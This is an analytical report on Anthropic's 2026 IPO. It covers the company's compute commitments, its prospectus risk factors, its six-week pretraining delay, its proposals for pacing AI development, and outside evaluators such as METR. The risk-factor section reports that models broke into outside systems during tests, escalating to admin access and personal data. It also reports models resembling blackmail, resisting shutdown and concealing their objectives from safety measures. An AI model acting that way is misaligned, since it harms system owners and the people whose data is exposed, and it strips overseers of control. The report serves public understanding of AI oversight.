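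In its filing, Anthropic describes $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion as less certain. These agreements either include a right to terminate or require certain conditions to be met before work can begin, such as the supplier borrowing money, finding a site or getting a regulator's approval. Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls due in the first 12 months, Radar Digital reports, so cancelling these agreements would do little to reduce the next year's bills.

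The SpaceX contract was unusually flexible, at least in its early form. In June, PitchBook described a deal worth $1.25 billion a month that either side could end with 90 days' notice. Forlini does not mention such an exit when describing the larger deals that followed. If the same terms still apply, Anthropic could cut its payments to SpaceX more easily than those to its other suppliers.

The reported exit terms mostly cover suppliers that fail to deliver or cannot meet the conditions for starting, and none applies because Anthropic decides to slow down. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a law limiting the speed of AI development, which Amodei wants, would release Anthropic from its minimum payments. If the payments continued, Anthropic would have a financial reason to prefer a mild limit.

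But the contracts are for computing power, which Anthropic has considerable freedom to use as it chooses. It could spend longer testing a model, run more alignment experiments or serve more customers with existing models without changing the minimum payments. Slower development would become a financial problem only if it slowed revenue growth.

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage, and many can cut back or cancel with little or no notice. Kahn reports that, as of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It has been trying to move businesses onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments in return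 for lower prices.

This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down together. If it slowed alone, customers could switch to a better model from OpenAI or Google, while its bills stayed the same. Customers would have less reason to leave if all the leading companies slowed at once. Amodei's insistence on coordination therefore suits Anthropic's finances as well as his safety argument. That does not make the argument wrong, since other companies with large computing bills face the same problem.

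Anthropic could probably afford a modest slowdown in the near term. Its existing cash and the proceeds from the IPO and the private sale add up to about $237 billion before fees. That would cover more than two years of contracted payments even if customers paid nothing, though salaries and other costs would use up some of it.

The later payments, which average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, are harder to meet without growth. To keep computing costs at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion a year in revenue, roughly three times its third-quarter rate. It might get there by selling its current kind of model to more customers, but investors were surely expecting more capable models.

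Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic allows for disappointing growth. He explained that the company had to order capacity years before it knew how much revenue that capacity would bring. If it ordered too little, customers would go elsewhere, and if it ordered too much, it might not be able to pay. He said Anthropic planned around a scenario near the 10th percentile, so he expected growth to be better than this about nine times out of ten. If Anthropic still plans this way, a slowdown that reduced growth only moderately should not threaten its ability to pay. But most of its current contracts are newer than that remark, so it is uncertain how much of the safety margin remains.

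Anthropic can also delay some payments, because Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash for chip rent. Rijo reports that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent would grow into a debt of about $1.43 billion after four years. The notes would help Anthropic through a short slowdown but would make a long one more expensive.

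Other financing depends more directly on growth. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so slower sales could leave Anthropic with less money when it needed more. In the public version of the contract, Anthropic blacked out the targets, the chip prices and the amounts of capacity required for Amazon's funding. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much slower Anthropic could grow before it began to lose this funding.

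## What did Anthropic tell investors about the danger?

In the prospectus it published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems and that its safeguards were incomplete. Amodei had described many of the same dangers in September, but Anthropic described them to investors more cautiously and mainly as threats to its business.

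### What the risk factors cover

The risk factors fill 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that they have more than four times as many words as Meta's did. Length is a poor guide to danger, though, because many of the pages cover ordinary matters, such as losing key staff or local opposition to data centres. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, used 50,400 words to Anthropic's 69,800, but Mills considered Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes".

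Anthropic's main warning about humanity's survival is one long sentence, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by researchers, regulators and others outside it. The concern is that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity without proper safeguards, particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

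Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought it was downplaying the danger "quite a lot". The sentence does leave out whether the company's leaders share the concern. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but the sentence contains no figure. A lawyer would prefer to omit one, because it will remain true that people have raised concerns, whatever happens later, whereas a percentage would prompt questions about how Anthropic had arrived at it.

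Anthropic was more direct about losing control of its models, warning that increasingly autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". This could happen if the systems' aims differed from people's, if someone specified a goal badly, or if the systems tried to preserve themselves. Claude does more and more of Anthropic's safety research, so a misaligned model could also undermine the work meant to catch misalignment, or introduce flaws into the training of later models.

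Anthropic added that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that this might reduce its ability to measure how well aligned they are. This complicates Amodei's plan, because embedded evaluators would presumably depend on many of the same measurements.

Some of the disclosures describe past incidents. Four Anthropic models got into outside systems without permission during cybersecurity tests. Mills reported that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more login details, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also told investors that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and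 had tried to resist shutdown.

Anthropic wrote that its most capable models had shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It acknowledged that its safeguards, which are meant to detect and block misuse, "are incomplete" and had not always worked.

Anthropic told investors that these dangers could hurt its finances. A serious incident could damage its reputation and bring in regulators, even if another company's model caused it. The harm could also be too large for any one insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, to cover.

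Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else, and called for a second kind of prospectus. DMNews similarly argued that investors can buy a share of the upside, but nobody can pay to avoid the downside. Anthropic did say little about the risks to the public, but that is due more to the law than to Anthropic.

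### What caution could cost shareholders

Shareholders also face the opposite risk, that Anthropic will turn down profitable business for safety's sake. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that the company's duty to balance profit against benefit to humanity might lead some investors to value the stock lower.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a dispute with the Pentagon could do the company "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay purchases or not buy at all. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district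 court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September.

The Pentagon dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue over a principle, but it concerned how a customer could use existing models. Holding back a new model would be a different kind of sacrifice. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It also admitted that the models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. If that happened, the company would have to choose between waiting and going ahead with weaker protection.

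Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He concluded from the filing that it would admit embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would pace its development only if the rest of the industry did too. Its safety policy no longer required more than that. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, says that in February Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from the policy and replaced it with goals it called ambitious but nonbinding.

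So investors had to guess how often the directors would choose caution. They got some new evidence on 30 November, after the sale, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*).

### Who could hold back a model

Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors can weigh humanity's interests when they decide whether to delay a lucrative model. Who sits on the board depends on an unusual set of shares. The company has five classes of common stock, only one of which was for sale in the IPO, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic describes them on the cover of the prospectus:

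| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders, which holds a single share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
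| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Between them, the Trust and the founders can choose the whole board. Selling more Class A shares would not change this, because the founders' 50.1% stays fixed.

The trustees are supposed to know about AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but they cannot order Anthropic to withhold a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a release they thought was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace some of them. The Trust is therefore better suited to picking cautious directors in advance than to stopping an imminent launch.

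The Trust's hold on the board was also fragile before the IPO. Its appointees became a majority in April, when it added Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis, according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. But by early October one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left its appointees with three of the six occupied seats, and under the rules at the time the chief executive, Amodei, broke ties. He could have won a vote against all the Trust's appointees if the other two directors had sided with him.

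The agreement that governs the Trust is not public either. loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust, but outsiders cannot check how large that majority must be.

For now the founders have the stronger position. Any four of the seven can decide how to cast the Class F vote, as Wise (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If they cannot form a majority, the vote generally follows that of Class A shareholders, so disagreement among the founders could give public investors real influence. Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which will take charge only once enough founders have left. He thought the Trust looked like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety.

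The founders' protection from shareholders would apply just as well if they decided to speed up.

### The prospectus and the September essay

Amodei wrote his essay for the public and governments, whereas Anthropic's lawyers helped prepare the prospectus for people deciding whether to buy shares. The two documents overlap a good deal but differ in emphasis and precision.

| Subject | September essay | Prospectus |
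|---|---|---|
| Safety work falling behind | Already happening, so the industry must slow down | A risk that could cause incidents and hurt the business |
| AI building better AI | Should proceed "very carefully, if at all" | The core of the business plan, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Agents acting on their own | A swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months | Could do harm "at scale"; press accounts mention no date |
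| Incidents at Anthropic | Similar to the Hugging Face break-in but less severe | Details of four models that entered outside systems |
| Outside evaluators | Anthropic will admit them whatever its competitors do | The same |
| Slower development | Companies should agree on limits, with government help | Anthropic will not do it alone, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Medicine | AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years | Cures are "within reach" if people manage AI well |

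Amodei's most striking dates and numbers seem to appear only in his essay. This is true of the benefits as well as the dangers, which suggests legal caution more than a wish to hide bad news. But Anthropic gave investors more detail about the incidents than Amodei had given the public in the essay.

The largest difference between what Anthropic told investors and what Amodei had said earlier concerns recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz describes it as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. In September, Amodei had questioned whether anyone should be doing it at all.

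The two statements are compatible, but the kind of law Amodei wanted would restrict something Anthropic had told investors it needed. People who read only the essay would not have learned how much the business depended on what the law would restrict.

### Questions about the timing

Journalists saw early on that Anthropic's public warnings would conflict with its share sale. On 10 September, two days before the essay, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the law firms working on the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would word a risk factor about the end of civilisation. Later that month, Reuters obtained an early draft of Anthropic's prospectus. The draft's risk section was 80 pages long, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026).

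Several writers thought the timing of Anthropic's calls for a slowdown was suspicious. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) had brought up the timing of the company's June statement. In September, Trent wrote that the timing of Amodei's essay "was not subtle". Karpf argued that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest could never be aligned.

These complaints were about motive. Securities lawyers seem to have said little in public about whether the essay broke the rules on publicity before a share sale. Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence, because Amodei had published similar essays before and did not promote the shares. The SEC declared the registration effective in November, but that is not a ruling that the essay was lawful.

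In the essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly forecast a possible takeover of the internet. This made it hard for the company to tell investors in its prospectus that the risk was remote. Anthropic also listed Amodei's reputation among its risk factors.

### What a risk factor proves

The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings because risk factors carry legal liability. For five years, according to the newsletter, talking about existential risk had little downside for the company and helped it stand out from competitors.

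This argument holds for the incidents. Anthropic could get into serious trouble for inventing or misdescribing a break-in, so its account of the four models is fairly strong evidence that they did roughly what it says. The argument is weaker for warnings about the future, because investors have little reason to sue a company for warning of a disaster that never happens. Liability therefore discourages companies from falsely reassuring investors much more than from overstating danger.

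Legal caution does not fully explain the warning, because SpaceX also builds frontier models and had the same duty to disclose, yet Mills treats Anthropic's warning as a first. One explanation is that Anthropic's leaders are more worried than SpaceX's. Another is that Amodei's estimate and that of Hubinger, the head of alignment science, were already public, so leaving out the danger would have helped any future plaintiff. If the second explanation is right, the risk factor mostly repeats what Anthropic's people had already said and adds little independent evidence that they meant it.

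The sentence is also weak evidence that Anthropic was using fear to sell shares, because a company that wanted to advertise the danger would be unlikely to do so in one cautious sentence among 93 pages of warnings. Ortutay, however, wrote that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is in some ways the company's main selling point.

Salesmanship is more likely to appear in the parts of the prospectus where Anthropic had more freedom. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful could do harm as well as good. They said they had founded the company largely to help the world get the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers. Elsewhere Anthropic predicted that AI would transform the economy more than electricity or the internet had. In the letter, the danger is part of the case for buying the shares,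 because it makes the technology sound powerful and Anthropic sound like the right company to handle it.

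## Did the companies slow down?

By early December 2026, Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and held back some releases. But Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in the ten weeks between Amodei's September essay and Anthropic's listing.

### The autumn releases

OpenAI released its GPT-6 models that autumn, including GPT-6 Astra, and then GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Its launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported results from the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

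In September the press had reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI before its share sale. Fable 5.2 came out the day before Anthropic began presenting to investors, which fits that report. But Anthropic also had customers to keep, and it would have wanted a strong competitor to GPT-6 even without an IPO.

The releases don't show that Amodei was insincere in September. He had said that pacing would not halt training or technical progress, and Anthropic had probably begun training Fable 5.2 before he wrote the essay. A decision to slow down takes months to affect what customers can buy. Still, Anthropic chose to release the model when it could have held it back.

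OpenAI's record is also mixed. It said a pause in September had hurt its competitive position, but it still released two generations of Astra before the end of November.

### Did Anthropic pause training or release?

On 30 November, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", and news reports disagreed about what he had announced. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was pausing the release of its latest model. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported a pause in releases. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training.

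Anthropic had done both, as separate measures. The six weeks apply only to pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the full paragraph in which Amodei said pretraining had moved "from November to January". Johnson quoted another passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect dangerous requests.

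| Stage | What Anthropic did | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Moved the start of its next model from November to January | At least six weeks, and longer if safety progress is too slow |
| Use in research | Promised a wait before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment |
| Use by staff | Limited the use of one frontier model during further testing | No length given |
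| General release | Paused new frontier models and pushed back some launches | Until the misuse classifiers are good enough |

None of this affected the Claude models already on sale, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

Amodei wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve alignment and to protect the next model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run a copy without Anthropic's safeguards. He said the delay was not a response to any incident. Rumours had spread that weekend that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption, but the company then published the research and said it had no real-world consequences (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

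Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Most of the first group came from the teams that build and run the models. Based on figures Mowshowitz passed on in July, Anthropic had roughly 5,400 employees, so 100 people is about 2% of the company but a larger share of those teams. Gangwar adds that the company fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and built computing clusters with tightly limited access, to make its models harder to steal.

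A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Others replied that the company would lose its credibility for little benefit if it faked a pause, and that an employee would probably expose it.

The staff moves make a purely cosmetic delay less likely, because Anthropic loses the work those people were doing on new models. But outsiders have only Amodei's word that pretraining was due to start in November. An evaluator with access to the company's internal plans could check the date. Amodei said only that the decision was recent, so it is unclear whether Anthropic made it before or after selling shares on 18 November.

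### How much difference do six weeks make?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, for example, losing the full six weeks would cut its lead by nearly half. So Anthropic had begun to give up some of its lead without waiting for anyone else, which Amodei's September essay had not committed it to do.

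One way to picture the scale is to use the trend in how long a task AI can complete. METR measures this by how long the task would take a skilled person, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. Growth over six weeks, or 42 days, is therefore:

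2^(42/110) ≈ 1.30

That is an increase of about 30%. If the best model could complete a 27-hour task at the start of the six weeks, the trend would predict a 35-hour task at the end.

This is only a rough guide, because METR's trend describes the best models from the whole industry and Anthropic delayed one stage of work on one model. OpenAI and Google could keep the trend going without Anthropic. Anthropic itself could keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning and looking for better training methods. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so a 30% increase in their length does not mean a model is 30% more dangerous.

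Lifland's estimate is far smaller. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, he found that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought the true delay was slightly longer. On METR's trend, two to three days of growth is 1% to 2%.

The gap between 30% and 2% comes mostly from what Anthropic does during the delay. If its researchers spend the six weeks finding better ways to train models, the next model will start training late but learn more efficiently, making up much of the lost time. The delay will slow progress more if the best researchers and a large share of the computing power really do move to safety work. Lifland's estimate seems more accurate for capabilities, since Anthropic did not stop research. But it leaves out the main benefit Amodei hoped for, better security and alignment before the next training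 run.

Anthropic slowed down compared with its own plans, but it was almost certainly still moving faster than in 2025. METR estimated, according to ABC News, that the company's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself was responsible for much of the change. A company that worked at twice its old speed but stopped all development for six weeks of the year would still get about 77% more done than the year before.

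### A wait before each model helps build the next

The 14-day wait is shorter than the training delay but could matter more. For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei presented this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He pointed out that AI companies have used models for years to do routine work such as filtering data. He wanted to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement or understanding. A waiting period gives people time to study each model before it starts contributing to the next.

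The effect of the wait builds up because it applies to every generation of model. If a company trained a better model every 60 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest one out of capabilities research for almost a quarter of the time. Researchers could still use the previous model, so they would lose less than a quarter of their progress.

For legislation, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. Lifland estimated the effect of both versions on two milestones:

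| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland called generous. Anthropic's version covers only AI models that advance the frontier, and a company could avoid such a rule by making many improvements that are each too small to count. The model also cannot be used to determine whether two weeks is long enough to discover that a new system is misaligned, which is the purpose of the wait.

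### What should the law require?

The waiting period was one of five principles Amodei proposed for federal legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
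- A new model could not help improve its successors until the waiting period was over.
- The government would limit the pace of frontier development itself.

In June, Amodei had wanted the government to be able to block a model's release. He now also wanted it to be able to block training and internal use, which closed the largest gap in the earlier proposal.

On the fifth principle, Amodei considered two methods. The government could cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could stop them from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safeguards improved. Amodei said he was more "enthusiastic" about the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer, Johnson reported. Lifland preferred a cap.

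A cap is easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and measure how companies use them. But it would give careful companies no advantage. Under Amodei's method, a company could move ahead by solving safety problems, but someone would have to decide whether it had solved them. Lifland thought disputes over such decisions were unavoidable, given how little anyone knows about assessing these risks. He still wanted the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative was to trust companies to judge their own work. Amodei suggested giving the job to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

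Amodei also wanted states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' existing liability for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed with both positions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In October, he had written in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic would override so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei's November position was therefore either a concession or a sign that the draft had not represented his views.

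None of this was law by early December. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, had said regulating AI would be a priority for the majority his party won in November. The new Congress was due to meet in January, about when Anthropic planned to start pretraining.

### Had the evaluators started work?

On 18 September, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) that the consulting firm would test models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The METR team announced in October has six members, who work at Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

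Accenture brings money and staff, but it also earns revenue by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

Some critics doubted that METR could do the job either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thought the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff.

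Gyges wrote this in September, before the team had started. On 5 November METR published two assessments, which give a better idea of what it can do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated AI research. METR would have been unlikely to publish that less than two weeks before Anthropic priced its shares if it were merely doing the company a favour.

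The other assessment supports part of Gyges's case. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. But it can remove confidential details, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason, since publishing it might speed up the race that Amodei wanted to slow down. But the removal also means that the public has to trust METR's reading of the evidence.

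METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It did both, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is better than a company's own report, where readers may never learn that anything is missing.

Even full access did not produce a simple answer about speed. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Evaluators can probably tell whether a company delayed training as promised, but they will find it harder to confirm that it has kept to, say, half its previous rate of progress.

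It is less clear what happened at the other companies. Altman set no deadline for his September promise on evaluators, and it is uncertain whether an embedded team was working at OpenAI by early December. Musk had made no such promise for xAI beyond signing the White House accord. Unlike Anthropic, xAI is not known to have delayed training.

### Why each company wants the others to go first

Every company might decide to race even if each would prefer that they all slow down. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each slow down or race. The table gives illustrative scores for each outcome, with A's first. A higher score is better for that company.

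| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 3 by slowing down too but 4 by racing, because it can win B's customers. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing down and 2 by racing. A is better off racing in both cases, and so is B. So both race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

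The table also shows why each company would like the other to slow down first. Once B has slowed down and cannot easily reverse that, A will get at least 3 whatever it does. B knows this, so it has little reason to go first.

A promise to slow down together doesn't solve the problem if either company can break it secretly. Suppose the scores are monthly and the agreement lasts a year. A company that keeps its word earns 36 points, while one that races in secret all year earns 48. But if the other company finds out after a month and starts racing too, the cheating company earns 4 points in the first month and 2 in each of the other eleven, or 26 in total. With these numbers, a company gains by cheating only if it can hide the cheating for more than six months.

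Verification can therefore change a company's best choice even if no company becomes more generous. In a passage that Gyges quoted, Amodei called embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability" of pacing commitments. If evaluators at every company could spot a secret training run within a month or two, each company could slow down on condition that the others did. Having evaluators only at Anthropic reassures its competitors but gives Anthropic no information about what they are doing.

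The calculation would be less reassuring if a few months of secret work could produce a lasting lead. That might happen if AI systems were doing much of the research, since a small advantage could then grow quickly. An agreement would then need either much faster detection of violations or a stronger penalty than the other parties resuming development.

The scores also depend on how dangerous each company thinks racing is. If A believed that racing would probably end in catastrophe even if it won, it would no longer score winning above slowing down together. A would then be willing to slow down if it was confident that B would too. If A thought its own work was the main danger, it would slow down whatever B did.

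Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, used different numbers to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. In his example, Anthropic's leaders think things have an 80% chance of going well if their company builds very powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a competitor does, so stopping would make a good outcome less likely.

The argument is valid if those numbers are right, but every company can make it about itself. If OpenAI's leaders also think their company is the safest, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will stop, and the leaders of at least one must be wrong. The argument also leaves out the option of slowing down without stopping. Anthropic's six-week delay suggests that a leading company can slow down a little without letting a competitor take the lead.

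Amodei said Anthropic meant its example to encourage other companies to adopt responsible practices. The delay gives them only slightly less reason to fear that Anthropic will use a slowdown to pull ahead, because the delay is short and hard for them to verify.

### Anthropic and its former allies

By the time Amodei announced the delay, Anthropic had fallen out with many people in the AI safety movement, which had helped create the company. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during 2026, and that some argued it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement. Shortly before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters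 to call for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, spoke to them.

The disagreement is largely about what Amodei calls the "race to the top". He thinks a company at the frontier can raise standards for everyone by showing that responsible practices are compatible with success. When people accept jobs at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that once a few candidates do this, other companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

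Mowshowitz liked the idea but objected that Anthropic was also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He considered the safety standards at the "top" of this race woefully inadequate and did not think they justified the added racing. He also noted that candidates hoping to fit in at Anthropic might exaggerate how much a safety practice had influenced them.

Amodei accepted part of this criticism. He admitted that leading the field also speeds it up, and that Anthropic had surely made many mistakes. But he thought the company's record supported its strategy, because it had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz answered that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and sometimes does not.

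The events of the autumn give both of them some support. Altman promised within hours to match Anthropic on evaluators, which is the kind of imitation Amodei had in mind. But in the following weeks the two companies also responded to each other with more capable models. Judging the strategy as a whole requires estimating how fast and how carefully the industry would have moved without Anthropic, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

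Amodei and his critics disagree more deeply about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei wrote that "with the right choices" people could make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz thought this amounted to relying on good management and moderate caution. He wrote in his October essay that Anthropic looks great to people who think its current methods can solve the problem, while people who expect a much harder problem find the outlook grim for every company. A few extra weeks before each training run could be worthwhile if Amodei is right, but if the critics are right, Anthropic would be using those weeks to prepare for a system that nobody yet knows how to control.

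Critics also worried about the stock market listing. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported their view that being a public company would test Anthropic's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Amodei replied at the Nasdaq ceremony that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start.

The delay that Anthropic announced eleven days later was an easy early test, because its shares rose that day. A harder one will come in January, when the company has to decide whether its alignment and security are good enough to begin the training. Amodei has said he will postpone it again if they are not.

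## How did investors react?

AI-related shares fell around the world on 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development. Investors later bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic shares under a prospectus that warned of existential risks. The shares rose almost 16% on 30 November, when Anthropic said it was delaying the training of its next model.

If the warnings work as a sales technique, talk of danger should raise an AI company's value. But Amodei talked about danger and slowing down at the same time, and investors might like one and dislike the other. A dangerous technology may also be a powerful one that customers will pay for, while slower development probably means slower sales. Share prices combine both effects with those of everything else that happened that day.

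### The fall on 14 September

The biggest losses were among companies that supply the AI industry. The figures below are closing prices from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng)'s *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), except SoftBank's, which comes from the same site's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026).

| Company or index | Business | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.36% |
| AMD | AI and other chips | −4.4% |
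| Micron | Memory chips | −5.25% |
| ASML | Machines for making chips | −7.25% |
| Aixtron | Machines for making chips | −11.24% |
| Soitec | Materials for making chips | −12.58% |
| SoftBank | Investment, including a large stake in OpenAI | −10% |
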